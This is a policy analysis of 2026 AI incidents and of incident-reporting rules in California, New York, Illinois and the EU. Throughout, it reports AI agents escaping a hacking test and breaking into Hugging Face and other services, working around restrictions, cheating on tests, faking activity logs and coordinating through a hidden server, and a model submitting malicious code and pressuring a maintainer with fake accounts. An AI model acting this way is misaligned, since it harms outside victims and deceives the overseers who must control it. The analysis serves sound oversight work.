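In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026 and said that no harm had resulted. This time a government agency had the logs, so it did not depend on a company's account. But the institute was also partly responsible for the incident, so it had some of the same reasons as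 companies to be discreet.

Anthropic disclosed more incidents on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

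Anthropic's disclosure included the 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. The department would have had trouble spotting them by itself, because people often abandon online forms and an unfinished application wouldn't necessarily suggest an AI test. It is unknown when Anthropic noticed the applications or when the department learned of them.

The dates are clearer for a false tip that the Philadelphia police received in July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent it through a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police about it in early October. The tip had gone to spam, so it probably took up little of anyone's time.

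The police nonetheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their criticism was reasonable because Anthropic had no control over whether the tip went to spam, and a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Only Anthropic could have told the police that no witness was behind the tip, and it did not know this until September.

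There is little public information about some incidents. On July 20, the day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, KQED reported. Meta also disclosed a breakout within days of the Hugging Face news, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

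### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table lists the incidents in rough order, with all dates in 2026.

| Incident | Date of event | Detection | Notice to an authority or victim | Public disclosure | What the first account lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German website (OpenAI) | Spring | OpenAI: unknown | European Commission: by September 7, exact date unknown | Early September | When OpenAI knew and when it reported |
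| RubyGems (OpenAI, as inferred by researchers) | May 5–12 | RubyGems: by May 12. OpenAI: unknown | RubyGems: not by September 11, according to the researchers. Authorities: unknown | Attack: May 12. OpenAI's role: September 11 | Who was behind it |
| Australian health portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | Mid-August | Services Australia: September 10. Cyber agency: September 15 | September 24 | Details that Services Australia requested on September 22 |
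| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | Hugging Face: by July 16. OpenAI: alert July 19, link July 20 | Law enforcement, from Hugging Face: by July 16. Hugging Face, from OpenAI: July 20. Authorities, from OpenAI: unknown | Hugging Face: July 16. OpenAI: July 21 | OpenAI's: dates, other services, earlier warnings, agencies told |
| Three outside organizations (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 | Apparently, whether any government body knew |
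| UK AI Security Institute test (Anthropic's model) | July | Unknown | The institute ran the test. Project maintainer: unknown | By October | Unknown |
| State Department visa site (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October 9 | Unknown |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Police: early October | October 9 | Unknown |

Only three incidents have enough dates to separate the detection delay from the notification delay, and in all three the detection delay was longer. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach and told the victim the same day. For the Australian portal, detection took about eight weeks and notification took nearly four more. Detection also took up most of the interval for the Philadelphia tip.

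A deadline that runs from discovery would therefore have made the most difference in Australia, but even there it would not have shortened most of the delay. Australia also lost time after the notice arrived, with five days passing before the cyber agency heard about it and twelve before Services Australia asked OpenAI a question. An agreed contact at the right agency would probably have shortened those delays.

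These figures may make detection look faster than it usually is. They cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so they leave out any that a company missed because it never searched its old logs. OpenAI found the Australian breach only because Hugging Face had prompted it to look. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence didn't mean nothing had happened at their labs.

No government agency appears to have discovered any of these incidents itself, except the British institute, which was running the test. Hugging Face and RubyGems each noticed the attacks on them. Outside researchers found the German website and traced the RubyGems attack using material the agents had left in public. They would have had no such material in the Australian case, which, like the Philadelphia tip, came to light because the developer found it.

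Most of the disclosures also seem to have been voluntary. The breakouts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer did not trigger California's reporting law, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI's report to the European Commission is the only notice here that looks like a regulatory filing. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the European policy institute cep, credits both companies for their willingness to disclose but calls that willingness "a weak foundation for a security regime". Hugging Face would probably have disclosed the incident anyway because it had users to warn. OpenAI had less reason to, and it is still not known which agencies it contacted first.

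## What should a baseline report contain, and when should it be sent?

The idea of a shared minimum for AI incident reports goes back at least to March 2024, when CSET published a paper on hybrid reporting by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase. They wanted a single government body to write minimum requirements that other agencies and private organizations could adapt. A health regulator, for example, might add questions about patient privacy but would collect the same core facts as everyone else. Dixon and Frase called this a "federated" framework. It was also "hybrid" because companies would have to report some incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could submit reports too.

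Dixon and Frase drew on other sectors. In healthcare, voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Transportation had investigative boards that looked for root causes, so Dixon and Frase also recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

Dixon and Frase's 2024 paper is now mainly of historical interest. At the time, the US had no significant legislation in progress on AI incident reporting, but three states have since passed laws. The paper also left the contents of a report for later work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the components that Dixon and Frase proposed in 2025: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the context.

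### The minimum set of facts

Those components work well for studying AI harm in general, but an agency dealing with a live security incident has to decide what to do that day, so the list below combines common template fields with facts a response team needs.

| Field | What an agency can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time of the event and of detection | Tell possible victims which period of their logs to search |
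| Model and version | Work out who else runs the same model |
| Access the attacker or model had | Judge how bad the incident could get, and which passwords and keys need replacing |
| Who is affected | Warn them |
| Whether the activity continues | Decide how urgent the case is |
| Containment so far | See what is still open |
| Suspected cause | Find out whether others have the same weakness |
| Evidence kept | Check the company's account later |
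| A contact | Ask questions |

The model field should include the model's settings and which safeguards were on, as well as the product name. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, but OpenAI ran the agents in the test with reduced safeguards. An agency that received only the name might have mistakenly warned the public about the version sold to customers.

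The detection field should include how the company learned of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a company learns of a breach from the victim, an agency has reason to wonder whether the company's monitors have missed other incidents.

It can be hard to tell whether an incident is over. Six days after the Hugging Face breach ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left on an internal server and used it to regain administrator access there. A report should therefore cover whether the activity has stopped and whether any access gained during the incident still works, along with any indicators of compromise the company has found.

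The contact field is the easiest to fill in and perhaps to overlook. Agencies also need to publish a contact, so that a notice doesn't end up in a public inbox, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI planned to clarify who makes the main decisions in similar incidents. Its examples of these decisions include notifying affected parties, but not notifying a government agency.

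### What existing templates ask for

Sidhu and colleagues compare CSET's proposal with a draft template from the European Commission and a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All three cover timing, the AI system, the cause and the impact, but they differ in which details should be reported.

The Commission asks for the start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the end date could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The Hugging Face breach has at least three defensible end dates: July 13, when the intrusion ended; July 20, when OpenAI fully blocked the test; and July 29, when OpenAI shut down the last known model of the family involved.

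The Commission wants reports to identify the AI system by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. CSET wants technical documentation, such as model cards, which describe how a model works and what its limits are. The OECD asks mainly how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether it interacted with other systems. The OECD's questions fit the 2026 incidents best, because an unreleased research model probably has no serial number and the important fact about the Hugging Face agents was that they worked together.

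The Commission also focuses on harm to users, whereas the OECD covers a wider range of people and organizations. Hugging Face was not a user of the models that broke into it, so a form that covers only users would leave out the main victim. A simple solution is to count users and non-users separately, as the template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues does. However, that template is also designed mainly for ordinary products. Its choices for a system's intended use include medical diagnosis and hiring, but a company testing a model's hacking skills would have to choose "other".

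The templates differ on how much a company should say about the cause. The Commission expects more than one report, so at first it asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is. The OECD and CSET want a fuller analysis from the start. For example, the OECD asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much, misused it or made a mistake.

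Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an open problem, but their template is closer to the Commission's approach. A company first describes the suspected factors and ticks categories such as data, model, deployment or the organization's own rules, and can leave detailed analysis for later. They prefer specific prompts because companies may give vague answers to a general question about the cause.

For security incidents, the first report needs to explain the cause only well enough for an agency to tell whether others are at risk. In the Hugging Face case, the urgent fact was that the agents had used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that other companies also run. An agency could wait a few weeks to learn why the models went to such lengths to cheat on a test.

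### Reporting in stages

A company can report sooner if it does not have to report everything at once. Sidhu and colleagues propose a system in which the company marks each report as initial, follow-up or final. The agency gives the first report an identification number, which the company puts on later reports, and the system records when each report arrives. For dates and numbers, the company marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

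This makes it easier to balance speed and accuracy. A report that arrives after a full investigation will be more accurate, but the attacker may have moved on to other victims by then. A report written in the first few hours is more likely to contain mistakes, and writing it may take time from the people trying to stop the attack. Mistakes can also spread, as Anthropic's wrong figure for the speed of the GTG-1002 attacks did before the company corrected it.

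Some fields in a report take longer to fill in than others. A company knows almost immediately when it detected the incident and whom an agency should contact, but it may need days to find all the victims and weeks to establish a root cause. Setting a deadline for each group of fields therefore makes more sense than setting one for the whole report.

An incomplete notice can still be useful. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered the attack and had not finished checking whether customer data was affected, but it still advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

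Updates can change whom an agency needs to warn. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used accounts on four other services. Three days later, Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT) passed on information OpenAI had made public in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), telling readers in Thailand that the incident had affected more outside organizations than OpenAI first reported.

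A weakness of staged reporting is that a company can mark most fields "unknown" and delay completing the rest. An agency could reduce this risk by asking when the company expects to have each missing answer, but it would also need someone to follow up.

### A 24-hour rule based on safety claims

A reporting deadline is of little use without agreement on what counts as an incident. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes that companies settle the definition before they release a model. The proposal has three phases and covers only extreme threats to national security. Ortega modeled it on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

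In the preparatory phase, before it releases a frontier model, the company writes a "national security case", which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in realistic conditions. An incident is "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". If such a person used the model to find a serious flaw in a bank's systems, the company would have to report the event even if nobody had stolen any money.

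In the rapid response phase, the company notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after it discovers the incident. The agency coordinates emergency containment if appropriate.

In the last phase, called "hardening defenses", the agency can investigate the incident's cause using extensive access to test the model, some access to its internal workings, and relevant documents. It can then require all relevant AI companies to improve their security, including those that had no incident.

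Ortega's definition is useful because it covers near misses without listing every possible kind of harm. But it relies on the company's own claims, so a company that writes vague or modest claims will have fewer events to report. An agency would therefore have to review the national security cases as well as the incidents.

The proposal also focuses on publicly released models, although Ortega notes that companies could in principle write cases for internal use too. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so it would not have needed a case. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed one, and the breach might have weakened a claim about its hacking ability. The breach would not have undermined a claim that relied on the public version's safeguards, because OpenAI had reduced those safeguards for the test.

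### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organization in September 2026, responds directly to that summer's incidents. It makes seven recommendations to US states and the EU:

- Require companies to report near misses.
- Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
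- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent to whoever is running it.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.
- Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that other companies learn the lessons.

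Kara argues that reporting rules must have important gaps, because the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators despite existing rules in several jurisdictions. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies often report to regulators in confidence, and the public might not hear about an incident even when the rules work. Better evidence comes from California, where officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their reporting threshold.

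The recommendation to cover training, evaluation and internal use would probably make the biggest difference. Nearly all the known 2026 incidents happened during such work, so a law that applied only to released products would miss most of them.

Better tracing would help victims as well as agencies. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but could not tell whose agents had carried it out, and outside researchers took four months to connect the RubyGems attack to OpenAI.

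### Should a baseline cover near misses?

The recommendation on near misses is more controversial. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident but notes that the field has no consensus on whether they count. The OECD and the EU AI Act instead define incidents by the harm they cause.

One objection to wider reporting rules is that they could burden both companies and agencies, especially if a person has to review each report, as Sidhu and colleagues note. AI testing produces many failed attempts at misbehavior. On May 8, for example, an OpenAI agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task tried to use an internal server to reach the internet, and failed. If companies had to report every such attempt, an agency could receive far more reports than it could read.

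It is also unclear how to count near misses and recurring failures. Sidhu and colleagues ask what separates a near miss from an incident, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. OpenAI's agents misused the same kind of server repeatedly between May and July. A company could reasonably report that as one long incident or dozens of short ones, and the statistics would be very different.

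The Frontier Model Forum and others would therefore prefer reporting of near misses to be voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports only of high-consequence events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. This would keep the number of reports down, but it might make reporting the Hugging Face breach voluntary, since that breach killed nobody and shut down no infrastructure.

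Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, which is a reason to include them in a baseline report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A problem that looks minor at one company can also be serious when many companies have it.

A possible compromise is to require a report only when a model gets past a control. This would cover the agents' takeover of an OpenAI server, which the company discovered on July 5, but not the failed attempt of May 8. Companies could summarize failed attempts every few months. Agencies would get fewer reports, and most would describe something that needs fixing.

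### Evidence and investigation

An agency may be unable to check a company's report even if it is complete and on time. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but an auditor might arrive months after an incident.

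An early warning can be useful without any of this, since an agency doesn't need the full logs to tell a company to change its passwords. The gap LaRoche describes matters more later, when the agency wants to know whether the company's account of the incident is true and whether its repairs will work.

Containing an incident can quickly destroy evidence. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected systems. That is sensible containment, but it destroys evidence unless someone copies the disks first. A preservation rule would require that copy. There was no such rule, so two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the breach, state attorneys general had to tell it to keep its records.

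Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies keep, among other things, the model's inputs and outputs, its version and settings, and a dated record of changes to its safeguards and the tools it could use. They want companies to store these logs in a form that reveals any tampering. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because logs from a public product contain what users typed, and attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymized data. The risk is lower for internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, because most of those records concern the agents' own actions.

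An independent party also has to examine the evidence. Ortega would give a government agency the power to do this, and CSET wanted a separate investigative body. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the outside researchers and agreed with them on the scope of their work. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, which a regulator would especially want to assess.

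### An illustration: three reports on the Hugging Face breach

The table below uses public facts from OpenAI and Hugging Face to illustrate what OpenAI could have told an agency at each stage. It does not reproduce anything OpenAI filed. It assumes the first notice was due 24 hours after July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. "Too early" marks facts OpenAI probably could not have known yet.

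| Field | First notice, July 21 | Update, July 29 | Final report, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of event | Weekend of July 11–12 (estimated). Too early: when the agents first got out | Too early: the full sequence of events | Agents got out on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13 |
| Time of detection | Alert on July 19, link to Hugging Face on July 20 | No change | Related alerts on June 27 and July 5 |
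| Model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced safeguards | The unreleased model was a research prototype | The prototype did most of the hacking |
| Access | Some internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face. Too early: the full extent | Four accounts on four other services | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers and copied four private code repositories |
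| Who is affected | Hugging Face and the owner of an account on another service. Too early: Hugging Face's customers | The owners of all four accounts | At least one Hugging Face user, whose private file the agents copied |
| Whether the activity continues | OpenAI had stopped the test. Too early: whether any agent still had access | OpenAI found and shut down one more model from the same family | No known activity |
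| Containment | OpenAI blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts and cut off network access | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype | OpenAI rebuilt systems and expanded its monitoring |
| Suspected cause | Agents looked for test answers and used a flaw in JFrog's software. Too early: root cause | Too early: root cause | Agents shared tools and credentials through a server, and OpenAI let testing continue after early warnings |
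| Evidence kept | Files from the outside account, and storage from the compromised server that OpenAI took offline on July 5 | The prototype's weights | No change |
| Contact | A named person at OpenAI | Same | Same |

OpenAI could have filled in most of the first column within a day. It did not yet know how far the agents had gone or why its controls had failed, but an agency could have begun warning people without those facts.

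OpenAI's public post of July 21 left out some of the facts in the first column, including the dates, the name of the flawed software, and the account on another service. The day before the post, OpenAI had already found Hugging Face login details among files from that account. OpenAI had a good reason not to name the software publicly, because JFrog was still fixing it, but it could have named it in a confidential notice with much less risk.

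The update column shows why the duty to update should continue after a company thinks it has contained an incident. On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the prototype. The next day, it found another model from the same family still running and shut it down. Its public update that day did not mention this, and the technical report disclosed it four weeks later.

Even in the final report, OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing, so an agency might have wanted one more update. The timeline also comes largely from OpenAI, and an agency would need the preserved evidence to check it.

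GovAI's brief and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* both report that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. It is unclear when the company did so or how many of these fields the notification covered.

If the rules had also covered near misses, the first notice could have come on July 6. By then, OpenAI had found that agents had taken over an internal server, and had reported the flaw to JFrog. But the notice would probably have described a compromised server without explaining that the agents were using it to work together. OpenAI's responders had noticed on June 27 that agents were using the server as a message board, yet in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

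## What must AI companies report to California, New York and Illinois?

Three US states have laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report some safety incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of SB 315, describes the three laws as sharing a template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. They cover "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting rules differ mainly in the deadline, the recipient and the maximum fine.

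| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | 72 hours from learning of it |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
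| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new AI office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Required contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Little more than a date and a brief summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

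The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from discovery, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Illinois's deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, wrote in December 2025 that New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred. New York amended the act in March 2026. If the final text keeps that starting point, a company could spend a week deciding whether an event qualifies before the 72 hours begin.

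New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours came from a compromise. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days, as in California, and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. The legislature wanted 72 hours and also wanted companies to report threats they believed were imminent, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

In California, the 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most events count as critical safety incidents only after somebody has been hurt, so a developer that discovered its model was about to injure someone for the first time might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone.

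The fines are small for the companies that face them. Every frontier developer in California has to report, but the penalties apply only to "large" ones, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of its revenue for the year.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use the same list:

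- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

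A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Mayer Brown lists exclusions such as lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Under the first category, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft to California unless someone got hurt. But a stolen model could cause harm months later and in another country, when it might be impossible to trace the harm back to the theft. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI think companies should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has occurred.

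### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach had not met the threshold. Mission Local does not give Snow's reasons, but the first three categories are easy to rule out because nobody was hurt, there was no sign that anyone had taken a model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

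The deception category is harder. Arnold and Llerena break it into three conditions, all of which a case has to meet.

First, the model has to use deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which arguably meets this condition. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

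The case for deception became stronger in late August, when the research organization METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It is hard to see why an agent would fake a log except to mislead its readers. Snow had testified on August 10, before the report came out.

The second condition in SB 53 is that the deceptive behavior occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, and as KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to "leave the building". Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. Mission Local describes the law more loosely, as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exempt the breach because it began in a test.

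Third, the behavior has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. A break-in with limited costs and no injuries is also far less serious than 50 deaths.

That is probably the best reading of the law, although a regulator could reasonably disagree, since hundreds of agents had worked together without human direction to break into another company. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, according to Fortune (2026). That announcement makes the breach look more like evidence of catastrophic risk than it did in July.

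Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the test is circular. An agency often needs more information to tell whether a model was deceptive or whether a risk has increased, and reports are supposed to provide that information. But under SB 53, the developer has to answer those questions before it owes the state a report, and it has a reason to conclude that nothing catastrophic was involved.

SB 53 didn't cover the hijacking of the German website either, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The public can't easily check, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, according to the law firm Sidley. If no reports are published, companies may have had nothing to report, failed to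 report, or reported in confidence.

### How a complete legal report can still be partial

According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, California's SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher.

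If the Hugging Face breach had qualified, OpenAI could have given the dates as July 11 to 13, ticked internal use, and explained that its models had deceived it in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. For the description, it might have written, "During an internal security test, AI agents bypassed restrictions and accessed another company's systems. We have stopped the test." This report would arguably have been enough, but the state would still not have known which company the agents had attacked, which software flaw they had used, or whether they still had working passwords.

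This hypothetical report contains less information than OpenAI's voluntary post of July 21, which named Hugging Face and the released model and disclosed that the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw. A company can therefore meet its legal duty with a report that is less complete than what companies already publish.

A statutory report has a fixed recipient and a deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would have made little difference here. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. New York's deadline would have been July 23. For the Australian health portal breach, even California's deadline would have required an earlier report. OpenAI found that breach in mid-August, so the report would have been due around the end of the month, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia until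 September 10. However, the California report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento that had no connection with the portal.

SB 53 lets a developer amend its report if it learns more, but does not require it to. Even if the breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have left its original report unchanged after learning about the four other services.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer. Some are about how worrying the behavior was, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the prompts pushed the models toward cheating. They also ask whether the company had seen similar incidents, when it plans to restart testing, and with what safeguards. Most of these questions could wait for a second report, but the four required items would not answer any of them.

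SB 53 has two other channels that might fill some of the gaps. Under the first, large developers must give the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Such a summary might mention agents that keep escaping from tests. But it describes what the company thinks could happen, and the company may prepare it long after an incident.

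Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could contact the state directly. This would help most when the victim knows that an AI developer was involved. The people who ran RubyGems thought they were dealing with a spam campaign, so they would have had no reason to contact an office that handles frontier AI.

### The case for a narrow law

The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold by telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is sensible, since the state doesn't need a report under a law about catastrophic AI risk whenever criminals trick an AI company into paying a fake invoice. But in the Hugging Face breach, an AI company's own models escaped its controls. A law could cover such escapes without covering ordinary fraud.

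Governor Gavin Newsom's office argued instead that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). Starting with a narrow law and expanding it with experience is a reasonable way to regulate a new technology, as long as the state does expand it. Until then, the state learns little from the events the law leaves out.

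Think tanks skeptical of heavy regulation also like the law's general approach. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experimentation and let states base later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

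These are good arguments for requiring transparency instead of telling companies how to build their models, but they don't justify a narrow trigger for reports. Requiring a company to report a breakout doesn't restrict how it trains or tests its models. The Reason Foundation also expects the reporting provisions to produce information that lawmakers can use to improve the rules. If almost no incidents qualify, the state will get very little of that information, and the risks will stay hypothetical for longer than necessary.

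*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains that lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too soon and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to make this choice easier by generating evidence. *Trust but Verify* supports the law as a first step but recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

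The most practical defense of the narrow threshold may be that a broader reporting duty might have lost SB 53 votes or Newsom's signature. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener then wrote SB 53 as a compromise. Anthropic supported it, but according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

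Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this, so he had reasons to present its veto as a mistake. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in August. OpenAI may have learned from the breach, and it may also see that a large company can afford to comply with new rules more easily than a small competitor can.

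### How the laws could change

Arnold and Llerena propose several changes that would apply to all three states. First, they would require companies to report a wider range of events, based on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. For example, a company might have to report behavior it did not expect, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of its safety or security measures. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too.

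This would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which was unexpected, showed advanced hacking ability and involved a security failure. It would also cover many near misses, because a safeguard can fail without anyone being harmed. One weakness is that "unexpected" depends on what the company expected, so a developer whose agents had been escaping since May could say it had expected another escape in July.

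Observable events would be a clearer trigger for reports. A law could require a report whenever a model reaches a network its operator meant to block, uses a password nobody gave it, or runs code on an outsider's computer without permission. An engineer could check each of these in the logs without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Lawmakers could also keep a broader category to cover new kinds of behavior they might otherwise miss.

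Arnold and Llerena also want transparency laws to focus less on released products and more on models that the public cannot use. Companies usually use their best models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. SB 53 covers internal use in principle, since a company's report must state whether the incident involved internal use. In practice, the law's harm thresholds exclude most of what has gone wrong during internal use.

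Another gap is that SB 53 requires reports only of incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, so a company may not have to report incidents involving its smaller models. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that may fall below the computing threshold. A duty that applied to all of a frontier developer's models would avoid arguments about which model was responsible.

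Even that would leave out models that people download and run themselves. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, cites a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. A frontier developer might have no connection to such an attack and no logs of it. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents.

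To get fuller reports, Arnold and Llerena would let agencies write detailed rules on what companies must include. They would also give agencies investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until after an incident. New York is ahead of California on detailed rules, at least formally, because its new AI office has the power to write them. The office might be able to require reports to cover the victims, the suspected flaw and whether the activity is continuing, for example. Illinois's yearly independent audits will not start until January 2028.

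To limit the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymize some of them. They also warn that companies have an incentive to investigate less if they have to report only what their own risk assessments find and nobody sets minimum standards for those assessments.

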